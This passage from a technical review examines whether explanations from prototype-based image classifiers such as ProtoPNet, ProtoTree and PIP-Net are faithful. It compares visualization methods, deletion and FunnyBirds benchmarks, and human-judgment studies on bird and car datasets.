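| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, full birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
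| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

Upsampling does worse than SmoothGrad and PRP in every row, but the gap varies greatly. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 on test birds, PRP lowers the ratio by 0.32 more than random deletion does, and upsampling lowers it by 0.22 more, so upsampling finds a good share of the pixels that matter. On cars, the figures are 0.26 for PRP and only 0.06 for upsampling. For ProtoTree on birds, they are 0.33 and 0.03, so the pixels that upsampling marks matter little more than random ones.

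Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that cropping explains why upsampling does fairly well for ProtoPNet on birds. The bird fills more of a cropped photograph, so a misplaced region is less likely to miss the bird. ProtoTree used the full photographs, so the comparison doesn't show that its design caused the poorer result. The ProtoPNet trained on cars was also a weak classifier. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* lists its accuracy as 71.4%, compared with 88.8% for the ResNet-34 version in Huang and colleagues' benchmark.

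PRP and SmoothGrad mark scattered pixels, but the scattering probably explains little of the drop in score when those pixels are deleted. Many small black dots may disturb a network more than one black patch, yet in the random baseline, scattered deletions leave at least 93% of the score in test photographs.

The numbers can be compared within a row but not between ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, because the two networks compute similarity differently. Xu-Darme and colleagues also measured how much of a prototype's own training image they had to delete, in the order PRP ranked it, before the prototype's score fell below 20% of its original value. They had to delete less than 2% of the image for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 and about 7% for ProtoTree. They infer that ProtoTree's prototypes depend on a larger area, perhaps because many species share them.

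Another possible explanation is that ProtoTree needs more deletion simply because its score falls more slowly as distance grows. A prototype's distance to its own training image is zero. ProtoPNet's score falls to 20% of its maximum when the squared distance reaches about 0.19, if $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. With the formula that Xu-Darme and colleagues give for ProtoTree, the squared distance must reach 1.6 for the same drop.

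Comparing ProtoPNet's two backbones avoids this problem. The drop took about 7% of the image with both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, although VGG-19 has a smaller theoretical receptive field. The theoretical field is therefore a poor guide to how widely a trained prototype's evidence spreads, though the backbones also differed in their pretraining.

### Does the region touch the bird?

ProtoTree's explanations often seem to show branches, leaves or sky. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the bird outlines in CUB to check whether the network or the visualization method was responsible. They took the 2% of pixels that each visualization method ranked highest and counted this region as background if less than 5% of it lay on the bird. The table gives the percentage of background regions, again for prototypes and then for test photographs.

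| Network and backbone | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4 / 23.3 | 11.3 / 19.9 | 10.0 / 16.6 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1 / 8.8 | 0.9 / 6.1 | 1.4 / 8.0 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4 / 51.9 | 8.7 / 14.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

Half of ProtoTree's matches in test photographs appear to fall on the background when drawn with upsampling, but almost none do when drawn with PRP, and only one prototype still misses the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that upsampling creates a false impression of bias. The leaf that seemed to separate catbirds from terns may be an example, and redrawing that node with PRP would help to check this.

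The 5% rule exaggerates the contrast. A region of 1,000 pixels passes if 50 of them lie on the bird, even if the other 950 show leaves. This favors methods that mark scattered pixels. A random selection of pixels would usually pass if the bird filled clearly more than 5% of the photograph, while a compact square beside the bird would fail. PRP's 0.5% therefore shows that ProtoTree's matches nearly always involve some of the bird, but they may also involve the background. The deletion test is better evidence that PRP marks the right pixels.

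Cars have no such outlines in the Stanford data, so Xu-Darme and colleagues could not repeat this test on them.

### The argument from axioms

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, set a much stricter standard. They call an explanation faithful only if it satisfies six axioms that other researchers have proposed for methods that assign importance to pixels. They argue that upsampling breaks at least three:

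- *Dummy*: a pixel that cannot affect the score should receive zero importance.
- *Sensitivity*: a pixel that changes the score should receive some importance.
- *Completeness*: the pixels' importance values should add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for an empty baseline.

Their proof for the dummy axiom uses a tiny network with two convolutional layers. Each layer has a 3-by-3 filter with a one in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so it copies values down and to the right. The input is a 3-by-3 image in which only the top left pixel is on. The first layer moves that value to the center. The second layer keeps only every other position and moves the value to the bottom right of a 2-by-2 output. Upsampling would then highlight the bottom right of the image, although the evidence was in the top left.

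This proves that upsampling can fail, but not that it fails often, since nothing about training on photographs would push a backbone to shift everything towards one corner. The other two violations are less serious for a user. A rectangle that omits weak evidence breaks the sensitivity axiom, and a heat map that doesn't add up to the score breaks completeness, but either could still mark the right part of the bird.

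Wolf and colleagues propose ProtoPFaith, which uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result fairly among the players in a game. Here the players are the pixels. In principle, the method adds the pixels to an empty image one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the result changes when pixel $i$ is added:

$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(B_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

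In this formula, $n$ is the number of pixels, $\pi$ runs over all orders of the pixels, and $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of pixels added before pixel $i$. The network's output is $v$ when a baseline value replaces every pixel not yet added. With two pixels, suppose $v$ is 0 with neither, 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 5 with both. A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 3. B adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2, and the two values add up to 5.

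A photograph's pixels can be ordered in far too many ways to check them all, so ProtoPFaith estimates the averages by passing means and variances through the network. Even so, one image takes about 90 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-center processor. At that rate, a single map for each of CUB's 5,794 test photographs would take almost a year. The method also requires a change to ProtoPNet, so Wolf and colleagues dropped the logarithm from the similarity score and trained networks that classify directly from the squared distances.

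They tested 100 randomly chosen prototypes per network on the training images that supplied them. They removed pixels one by one in order of importance and added up the changes in squared distance, with a minus sign. A more negative total means that the method found more important pixels. On CUB, they report these values:

| Backbone | Upsampling | ProtoPFaith | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
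| ResNeXt-50 | −0.000446 | −3.72 | 8,300 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.000223 | −2.85 | 12,800 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | −0.000834 | −3.08 | 3,700 |

Ratios in the thousands seem inconsistent with the deletion test, where PRP improved on upsampling only from 0.39 to 0.31 for the prototypes of a ProtoPNet with ResNet-50. The missing logarithm may explain much of the difference. ProtoPNet's usual score is 9.2 at zero distance, and a squared distance of 0.001 reduces it to 6.8, a loss of 26%. A drawing can therefore do fairly well in the deletion test even if deleting the pixels it highlights barely changes the distance. The ratios are also large because the values for upsampling are so close to zero. Wolf and colleagues did not include a comparison with PRP or SmoothGrad. They also did not include a random ranking, which would have shown whether upsampling was better than chance.

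PRP would not count as faithful by their axioms either. They point out that LRP, on which PRP builds, can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Yet PRP did best in four of the five rows of the deletion test. The axioms and the test measure different qualities, and a method that breaks an axiom may still be the most useful one available.

The two teams also disagree about how much of the image affects a prototype's score. Wolf and colleagues conclude from their maps that a prototype draws on most of the image, often including large parts of the background. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that deleting less than 2% of the pixels could remove most of a ProtoPNet prototype's score. Both can be right, because deleting a few pixels may be enough to ruin a match even if the whole photograph contributed a little to it.

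### Which scores depend on the drawing

Most of the scores for the five networks rely on a region of the photograph, and upsampling usually supplies it.

| Score | Region | Depends on upsampling? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency and stability | 72-by-72-pixel box at the peak of the enlarged map | yes |
| Spatial misalignment | rectangle around the top 10% of the enlarged map | yes, for all four measures, since the attack spares the rectangle |
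| Purity | 32-by-32-pixel patch at the best match | no, but it also assumes that a grid position corresponds to the same place in the photograph |

No study appears to have computed consistency, stability or spatial misalignment for trained versions of the five networks using both upsampling and either a gradient-based method or PRP. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* makes the closest comparison, but it covers only that paper's own network and uses neither gradients nor PRP. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* uses PRP for its scores of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, but it also replaces the attack in the misalignment test with random noise, so comparing its scores with the older ones would not isolate the effect of the visualization method.

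The gap matters most for ProtoTree, which ranks last in both consistency and purity and is also the network for which upsampling does worst in the deletion test. Some of its low scores may come from boxes in the wrong place. Recomputing the scores could equally confirm them, if the evidence lies on different parts in different photographs.

Even the deletion test is missing for TesNet and ProtoPool. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that both methods inherited ProtoPNet's code, including its upsampling, and so could have the same problem. They planned to test ProtoPool because its focal similarity should keep prototypes away from the background.

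Some of the tools for a recomputation already exist. *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues, 2024) describes software that can draw the same match with upsampling, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, PRP or a random map. The software also includes a test that alters only the highlighted region, for instance by shifting its colors, and then alters only the rest of the image. If the drawing is good, similarity should drop a lot in the first case and only a little in the second. The paper reports no results from this test, and the version it describes supports only ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with support for the other three networks planned.

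Applying PRP to the consistency score would also require a new rule for placing the fixed-size box, because a scattered map has no obvious place for it. One could put the box where it encloses the most relevance and report the share enclosed. If that share were 20%, a high consistency score would mean little.

### A better picture of scattered evidence

A more accurate drawing can move the highlighted region to the right place, but it can't make the network rely on a smaller part of the photograph. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* argues this most directly. If the backbone's receptive field covered the whole image, the paper's drawing method would mark the entire photograph, which is correct but useless as an explanation. The paper therefore restricts the backbone's receptive field as well as changing the drawing method.

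However, a receptive field sets only an upper limit on which pixels can affect a match. If a small set of pixels accounts for nearly all of the match, as the deletion test suggests for some ProtoPNet prototypes, then the evidence is local and a more accurate visualization solves most of the problem. If the evidence is spread out, an accurate visualization is harder to read. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Their maps no longer let a user cut out a patch and compare it with another.

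A scattered map is also ambiguous. *ProtoMask* (2025) compares PRP maps from several networks on a test photograph. The maps for PIP-Net and ProtoPool each seem to show one attribute, such as the feather pattern or the grass in the background, while ProtoPNet's map spreads over the image. *ProtoMask* could not determine whether PRP was imprecise or the prototype had really learned something so diffuse.

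Using PRP or Shapley values also weakens the original case for prototype networks. Chen and colleagues contrasted their explanations with post-hoc ones, but PRP and Shapley values are both post-hoc analyses of the backbone, each with its own rules and approximations. The network still compares the image with prototypes as part of its computation, but the user has to trust a separate method to learn what was compared.

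*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) explains a prediction with a set of conditions on the network's internal features instead of highlighting pixels. Any image that meets the conditions must receive the same prediction, so an explanation can't also fit an image that the network assigns to another class, which no heat map can guarantee. But the guarantee only applies from the feature map onward, so it doesn't show which part of the bird produced those features.

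## PIP-Net under tests designed by others

PIP-Net leads on purity, a measure its own designers devised, but most other benchmarks don't include PIP-Net. Later tests by other research groups suggest that its prototypes are unusually stable, but that its explanations often miss the parts that decide the class.

### Consistency and stability on CUB

The supplement to *OPAL* compares seven prototype networks on consistency and the random-noise version of the stability score. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the seven, which scores color separately from shape and texture.

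| Network | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 | not stated |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 | match Huang and colleagues, ResNet-152 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 | match Huang and colleagues, ResNet-152 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 | match Huang and colleagues, ResNet-152 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 | not stated |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 | measured for the paper |
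| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 | not stated |

*OPAL* reuses published scores from Huang and colleagues and from the LucidPPN paper where they exist, and calculates the rest with the same protocol. The comparison does not specify whether PIP-Net's scores were copied from the LucidPPN paper or newly measured.

The table doesn't name any backbones either. Elsewhere, *OPAL* lists PIP-Net's accuracy as 84.3%, which is the figure for its ConvNeXt version, so the two scores probably describe that version too. If so, PIP-Net's 21.5-point lead over ProtoPNet in consistency combines the effects of a different design and a newer backbone. In the purity comparison, the backbone accounted for more than half of PIP-Net's lead.

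TesNet is missing from the table, although Huang and colleagues scored it on the same ResNet-152 as the three copied networks. Its consistency there is 48.6%, only 1.2 points below PIP-Net's. If we treat PIP-Net's 495 prototypes as independent, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the two networks are about equal. With DenseNet-121, TesNet scores 63.1%, 13 points above PIP-Net.

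PIP-Net's lead in stability is much safer. Among the other four networks, the highest stability on any of Huang and colleagues' backbones is TesNet's 67.5%, 22 points below PIP-Net's. *OPAL* suggests that PIP-Net's self-supervised stage may be responsible, which is plausible because that stage penalizes the network when altering a photograph changes which prototype matches a patch.

PIP-Net's finer grid probably helps as well. If noise moves the best match to a neighboring cell on a 7-by-7 grid, the 72-pixel box shifts by 32 pixels and still covers 56% of the old one. On PIP-Net's 26-by-26 grid, the box shifts by less than 9 pixels and covers 88% of the old one, so it is less likely to gain or lose a part.

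Stability also does not measure whether a prototype keeps its score. Janusz and colleagues show an image in which altering an irrelevant area changes which PIP-Net prototypes score highest. A prototype could lose its influence in this way without its box moving. This is a single example, and their misalignment test results do not include PIP-Net.

### Why only half of the prototypes are consistent

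A consistency of 49.8% seems low for a network with a purity of 0.93 on test images. Purity comes in steps of 0.1, so an average of 0.93 requires at least three quarters of the prototypes to score 0.8 or more. If consistency was measured on the same ConvNeXt version, at least a quarter of all prototypes show the same part in eight or more of their ten best patches but fail the 80% threshold on a wider set of photographs. The consistency test also used a larger box, which should have made it easier to pass.

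Weaker matches are one likely cause, because purity leaves them out. The part labels may be another, because purity treats the left and right leg as one part, while Huang and colleagues count them separately. A prototype that matches either leg can therefore score lower on their measure. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* merges left and right when it computes consistency, partly because training flips many of the images. It also calls the 80% threshold arbitrary.

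A third possible cause is the choice of photographs. *OPAL* defines both scores on test images from a prototype's assigned class, but PIP-Net's prototypes have no assigned class, and the comparison gives no rule for choosing their images. The options include the species for which the prototype has the largest weight and every species for which it has a nonzero weight. An average PIP-Net prototype contributes to about 117 test photographs, about as many as there are for four species. Testing it on one species would therefore ignore most of its matches, while testing it on all species with nonzero weights could include many photographs in which it barely responds. The score of 49.8% could change considerably with this choice.

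### Synthetic birds with removable parts

Consistency and stability do not measure whether the displayed parts determined the prediction. A direct test would remove a part from the bird and check how the prediction changes, but blackening the beak in a photograph produces an image unlike anything in the training data. FunnyBirds avoids this problem by using computer-generated birds. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) describe the dataset in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*. Each bird has five parts: a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The parts come in 26 variants in total, and each of the 50 classes has its own combination. Some of the 50,000 training images show birds with missing parts, so a test image of a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. Michalski and colleagues add that the dataset includes an exact outline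 of every part.

To score an explanation, the evaluator first adds up its values inside each part's outline, which gives every part an importance. The *single deletion* score compares these values with the effect of removing each part:

$$\text{SD}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\rho(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test images, and $\rho(x)$ is the Spearman rank correlation between the importance of the parts in image $x$ and the drop in the class total when each part is removed. A perfect ranking gives a score of 1, an unrelated one about 0.5 and a reversed one 0. For example, an explanation might rank the parts as beak, tail, wings, eyes and feet when removing the tail lowers the class total slightly more than removing the beak. If the rest of the order is right, the correlation is 0.9 and the image scores 0.95.

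*Target sensitivity* measures whether an explanation captures the parts that distinguish one class from another, which are known because the birds are synthetic. Four further tests concern completeness. The controlled synthetic data check compares the parts the explanation marks as important with sets of parts known to matter. The preservation check keeps only the marked parts and tests whether the prediction stays the same, while the deletion check removes those parts and tests whether the prediction changes. The distractibility score is high if the explanation leaves irrelevant parts unmarked.

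Of the five networks, only ProtoPNet and PIP-Net have detailed results on these tests. Opłatek and colleagues scored ProtoPNet with two kinds of explanation, and *Tell me why* provides the PIP-Net figures.

| Measure (1 is best) | ProtoPNet, rectangles | ProtoPNet, similarity maps | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Single deletion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
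| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Deletion check | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The last two columns are the fairest to compare because *Tell me why* uses a method similar to Opłatek and colleagues' similarity maps, although two teams trained the networks separately.

### PIP-Net's zero

PIP-Net scored zero on target sensitivity, though its prototypes scored 1.00 for both consistency and stability in the same experiment. *Tell me why* explains the zero by saying that PIP-Net's prototypes often fail to highlight the discriminative features that the network used to classify the image. The paper doesn't trace how the network uses a feature without highlighting it.

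The backbone may pass information from elsewhere in the photograph to the matched grid position, so a prototype whose best patches all show wings might respond only when the beak also has the right shape. PIP-Net reaches 99% accuracy on FunnyBirds with an average of only two prototypes per prediction, so each prototype may well carry information about more than one part. One test would be to remove the beak and check whether the wing prototype's presence score falls.

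The target sensitivity score of zero may exaggerate the problem. With two prototypes per prediction, several of the five parts may receive no importance. If target sensitivity compares the importance of these parts and counts a tie as a failure, a very short explanation could score zero without favoring the wrong parts. The high distractibility score is also to be expected from an explanation that marks very few parts.

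The preservation and deletion checks make it harder to dismiss the result as a side effect of short explanations. If PIP-Net relied on only one or two marked parts, keeping them should usually preserve the prediction and removing them should usually change it. PIP-Net scores 0.22 and 0.21 on these checks, against 0.84 and 0.89 for ProtoPNet. Its single deletion score of 0.58 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.16, so a part's importance in the explanation is a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

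Much of this is hard to see in the overall score of 0.64 that *Tell me why* gives PIP-Net. That score matches the average of five scores, including accuracy (0.99) and background independence (1.00), neither of which measures whether the explanation marks the right parts. The other three, completeness, correctness and contrastivity, average 0.40.

The perfect consistency score also needs some caution. *Tell me why* multiplies a prototype's map by its contribution to the class total and counts a part as covered if the result exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside the part's outline. When a prediction uses only two prototypes, each can contribute a lot, so even a faint match may pass. A prototype that faintly covered the whole bird would count as perfectly consistent. ProtoViT, a transformer-based prototype network that uses about 504 prototypes per prediction, may have had the opposite problem. Its scores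 of 0.00 for consistency and 0.98 for stability are what we would expect if most contributions were too small to pass the threshold, with or without noise.

PIP-Net also has high purity on real birds, so the evidence on coherence does not depend on this one rule. PIP-Net's FunnyBirds results therefore show that a prototype can appear to stand for one part while the explanation omits other parts that the model used. *Birds look like cars* (2025) concludes more broadly that explanations from networks designed to be interpretable can be misleading and that users should not assume they are reliable.

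### ProtoPNet and an error in the code

ProtoPNet's original FunnyBirds scores were too low because of an error in the published code. Its single deletion score was 0.24, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.52 and would mean that its explanations tended to rank the parts in the wrong order. Opłatek and colleagues found the error, and correcting it raised the single deletion score to 0.75 and target sensitivity from 0.46 to 0.56.

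They also objected to how the benchmark represents ProtoPNet's explanations. The benchmark fills each prototype's rectangle with the prototype's highest score, multiplied by its weight for the class, and adds up the rectangles. In one example, a rectangle covers almost the whole bird, so the eyes get an importance of 333, although their importance in the similarity map is zero. Using the similarity maps instead raised the single deletion score to 0.83 and the target sensitivity score to 0.64. Three of the four completeness scores fell slightly, which Opłatek and colleagues attribute to the fact that the large rectangles had marked too many parts as important.

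The faulty score may appear in later work. Janusz and colleagues report an overall FunnyBirds score of 0.48 for ProtoPNet, compared with 0.73 for their own network, ProtoQuant. They don't explain how they obtained ProtoPNet's score, but it equals the average of the faulty code's values for completeness (0.75), correctness (0.24) and contrastivity (0.46). Averaging the corrected values gives 0.69 for rectangles and 0.74 for similarity maps. If the 0.48 does come from the faulty code, correcting it removes nearly all of ProtoQuant's lead.

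ProtoPNet's scores also vary with the backbone. In Opłatek and colleagues' reimplementation, which used similarity maps, ProtoPNet scored 0.73 on single deletion with ResNet-50, but 0.48 with VGG-19 and 0.49 with DenseNet-169, no better than an unrelated ranking. Target sensitivity was instead lowest with ResNet-50, at 0.50, compared with 0.80 for VGG-19 and 0.67 for DenseNet-169. PIP-Net's lower score on single deletion could therefore be partly due to its backbone, although none of these ProtoPNets scored near zero on target sensitivity.

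### Changing the colors of real birds

FunnyBirds tests whether an explanation marks the right parts, but a correctly marked part may not show which of its features mattered. For example, a prototype illustrated by ten patches of yellow throats could be responding to the color, the shape or the texture of the feathers. Pach and colleagues tested PIP-Net's dependence on color by randomly shifting the hues in CUB photographs and rescaling each pixel to preserve its brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%.

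LucidPPN's accuracy fell much less, from 81.9% to 71.7%. The half of LucidPPN that works on grayscale images stayed at 80.3%, so shape and texture are enough to identify most of the birds. PIP-Net relied much more on color, and a user could not have learned this from its patches alone.

PIP-Net can reasonably rely on color for birds, since many species differ mainly in color and a birdwatcher would also struggle to identify a cardinal turned blue. Stanford Cars would be a more revealing test because the same car model comes in many colors. The grayscale half of LucidPPN was as accurate on that dataset as the whole network, at 91.7%. If shifting the hues reduced PIP-Net's accuracy on cars, a prototype that seemed to stand for a headlight or a grille would partly be detecting paint color.

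## What human judges preferred

In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether explanations made sense. The scores described so far come instead from part labels, altered photographs or synthetic birds. The study covers ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet and ProtoPool, but not PIP-Net. The judges liked TesNet's prototypes best and ProtoTree's second best, although ProtoTree has the lowest purity and consistency of the four.

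### Choosing between two pictures

Davoodi and colleagues trained the four networks on CUB, Stanford Cars and seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs and their relatives. They added Deformable ProtoPNet, another ProtoPNet variant called SPARROW, and ACE, which extracts recurring image patches from a trained classifier but does not classify images itself. They gave every network a ResNet-18 backbone and trained it until it reached 70% accuracy, or 90% on the ImageNet classes. The exception was ProtoPool on Stanford Cars, which they used even though it reached only 49.5%.

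They outlined the area where the enlarged similarity map exceeded 70%, rather than using ProtoPNet's rectangles, because a rectangle can include parts of the bird that the map never marked. The outline follows the map more closely, but it still comes from upsampling, so it can be in the wrong place for the same reasons as the rectangle.

In the first task, a judge saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the better one. The instructions defined a good region as one that contains identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. In the second task, each option was a prototype paired with its match in another photograph, and the judge chose the pair whose regions were more alike. The researchers selected the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction, since minor ones might have no real counterpart in the photograph.

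Workers had to answer all seven practice pairs correctly before taking part. Each batch of ten contained two pairs with known answers, to catch careless workers. A forced choice shows only which option is better, so Davoodi and colleagues ran both tasks again with new pairs and two more answers, "both" and "none". The table gives the percentage of a method's appearances in which judges chose it. The "acceptable" columns include the answer "both".

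| Network | Prototype preferred | Prototype acceptable | Match preferred | Match acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.26 | 95.18 | 71.88 | 42.98 |
| ProtoTree | 63.64 | 89.56 | 51.93 | 34.97 |
| ProtoPNet | 51.65 | 65.50 | 64.47 | 40.41 |
| ProtoPool | 47.41 | 61.11 | 48.25 | 31.71 |
| Pairs judged, all seven methods | 1,104 | 1,304 | 1,156 | 1,984 |

Judges accepted most prototypes when shown them alone, but accepted fewer than half of the matches from any network. The "this looks like that" explanations therefore usually failed to convince them that the two regions were alike.

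Davoodi and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, much as Nauta and colleagues did with their example of suns and dogs. A network classifies a photograph correctly if the right class's prototype is closer to it than the others are, even if the match is poor. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the ImageNet classes with only seven prototypes, one per class, and those prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched.

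Each method's percentage depends on which methods it was compared with. TesNet leads ProtoPNet by seven points in the forced choice between matches, but when judges compared the two directly, they chose TesNet 49.6% of the time. TesNet leads because it beat the other methods by wider margins than ProtoPNet did. Judges preferred TesNet's prototypes to ProtoTree's 56.6% of the time, but this result isn't decisive either, because each pairing of methods had only about 53 pairs on average. The published tables also pool the three datasets, so they don't show whether judges ranked the networks differently on birds and cars.

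### Guessing the network's decision

A third task tested whether people could work out a network's prediction from its explanation. Participants saw a photograph and its ten most strongly activated prototypes. Each prototype came with a confidence value relative to the top match and a class number instead of a class name. ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes, so each came with three class numbers. Participants then guessed which class the network had predicted.

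Across 607 explanations from five networks, the judges were right for 96.0% of ProtoPNet's, 92.9% of TesNet's and 48.8% of ProtoPool's. Davoodi and colleagues left out ProtoTree because its explanations are paths through a tree.

Participants could have scored high without understanding the pictures. If seven of the ten prototypes have the number 41, a participant can answer 41 without looking at the birds. The task shows that ProtoPNet's final sum is easy to follow, which was already fairly clear.

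The preparation for this task involved no judges, but it is more informative about faithfulness. Davoodi and colleagues removed all but the strongest prototypes for each CUB photograph and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. With ten prototypes left, ProtoPNet kept most of its predictions, while ProtoPool kept 12%. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, ProtoPool kept only 39%. A list of ProtoPool's ten strongest matches therefore usually omits evidence that decided the class.

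The guessing task used only photographs for which the model's prediction stayed the same when only the ten prototypes with the highest activation were kept, so ProtoPool's 48.8% comes from a small minority of cases. ProtoPool might do better with a different display, because the prototypes assigned to the predicted species are not necessarily the ten with the highest activation in the whole pool.

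### HIVE: can people tell right from wrong?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) had already tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with people, using CUB photographs and models trained in earlier work. It also tested BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image regions, and GradCAM, a post-hoc method that draws a heat map for an ordinary classifier. Each of its 19 studies had 50 participants.

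In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated, on a four-point scale, how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. Half of the predictions were wrong. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the correct one. For ProtoTree, they followed the network's path to the last two nodes and made those two decisions themselves, ending at one of four species. Participants never saw species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

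| Result on CUB (%) | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 73.2 | 66.0 | 72.4 |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 53.6 | 62.8 | 67.2 |
| Correct species picked from four (chance: 25) | 54.5 | 33.8 | 71.2 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. With ProtoTree, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones, so its explanations did little to help them spot errors. On the distinction task, participants did worse with either prototype network than with GradCAM, even though the networks' designers had presented built-in explanations as an improvement on post-hoc ones. The figures in that row cover only photographs that the models classified correctly. When GradCAM's classifier was wrong, participants identified the correct species 26.4% of the time, about the rate expected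 from guessing.

The distinction task also helps to interpret ProtoPNet's 96.0% in Davoodi and colleagues' guessing task. The right answer in both tasks is the species the network predicted. Kim and colleagues removed the similarity scores and shuffled the prototypes, and participants found the answer 54.5% of the time. Davoodi and colleagues displayed class numbers and confidence values, and participants almost always found it. The studies differ in other ways, but we would expect this gap if most people read the answer from the numbers.

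### The gap between human and model similarity

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its matched region, from 1 to 4. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's own scores was 0.06, practically zero. ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between photographs, so they used a rank correlation instead. It was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, neither statistically significant. They conclude that people and these networks judge similarity differently.

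The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are consistent with a calculation from only ten data points, where a correlation must reach about 0.63 in either direction to be significant. Kim and colleagues write that they found no significant *negative* correlation, which implies that agreement would have produced a negative number. That would make sense if they compared the ratings with each prototype's rank among the ten prototypes for its class, with rank 1 as the closest match. If so, the correlation of −0.52 suggests moderate agreement, though the test was too small to confirm it.

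Participants' judgments were at least consistent with their own similarity ratings. *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* reports that in ProtoPNet's agreement task, participants gave prototypes an average rating of 2.9 for the species they believed to be correct and 2.0 for species they rejected. They had understood that the predicted species should be the one with the most similar prototypes.

Davoodi and colleagues raise several objections to HIVE:

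- It covers only two prototype networks and one dataset.
- People use fine-grained rating scales differently, so the ratings are unreliable.
- Its rectangles are often too large.
- It assumes that every prototype is understandable in itself, even one that shows only background.
- It relies on species labels, although participants may not know how 200 kinds of birds differ.
- It groups the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, so people do not follow the process that the network uses.

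The complaint about rating scales applies to the similarity ratings and the agreement task, but not to the distinction task, where participants picked one of four options. Kim and colleagues deliberately hid the scores, because people who see that a network rates a match highly may rate it highly themselves. They also deliberately used participants who knew little about birds, since an expert could name the species without the explanation. The objection to the rectangles is stronger, because a region that covers most of a bird gives people little idea of what to compare.

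Despite these disagreements, Davoodi and colleagues' results support HIVE's main finding. Their study used pairwise choices, tighter outlines and six part-prototype networks, and judges still accepted at most 43% of any network's matches.

Davoodi and colleagues also left ProtoTree out of their third task because, they write, HIVE had found its tree structure interpretable. That finding rests on participants correctly answering 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree. When shown ProtoTree's actual explanations, participants were not significantly better than chance at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, even when asked to name the first step they disagreed with. People can follow a decision tree and still be unable to judge whether a prototype is present in a photograph.

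### Why judges like ProtoTree's prototypes

Judges found 89.56% of ProtoTree's prototypes acceptable, even though its purity is 0.13 and its consistency is at most 21.5% on the ImageNet-pretrained backbones. The most likely explanation is that a judge in the first task sees one picture per prototype, while purity and consistency are measured across many. A judge would accept a node illustrated by a crisp outline around a beak even if its next nine matches were wings, branches and plain feathers.

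No one has tested this explanation directly, but the second task offers some support because it adds one more photograph. ProtoTree beat ProtoPNet in 67.0% of their direct comparisons and ProtoPool in 63.5% on prototypes alone, but only 43.2% and 40.2% on matches. It also lost to each of them in direct comparisons when judges could answer "both" or "none".

This is not conclusive, because the judges also answered different questions in the two tasks. TesNet's acceptance rate fell by 52 points between them, almost as much as ProtoTree's 55, although TesNet has the highest consistency of the four. So a large fall is not a reliable sign of an inconsistent prototype.

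Davoodi and colleagues offer another explanation, which they did not test either. A ProtoTree has to classify a photograph with a short series of decisions, so training forces it to choose distinctive parts as prototypes. This would also explain its weaker matches, since a node only has to separate two groups of images and doesn't need a close resemblance.

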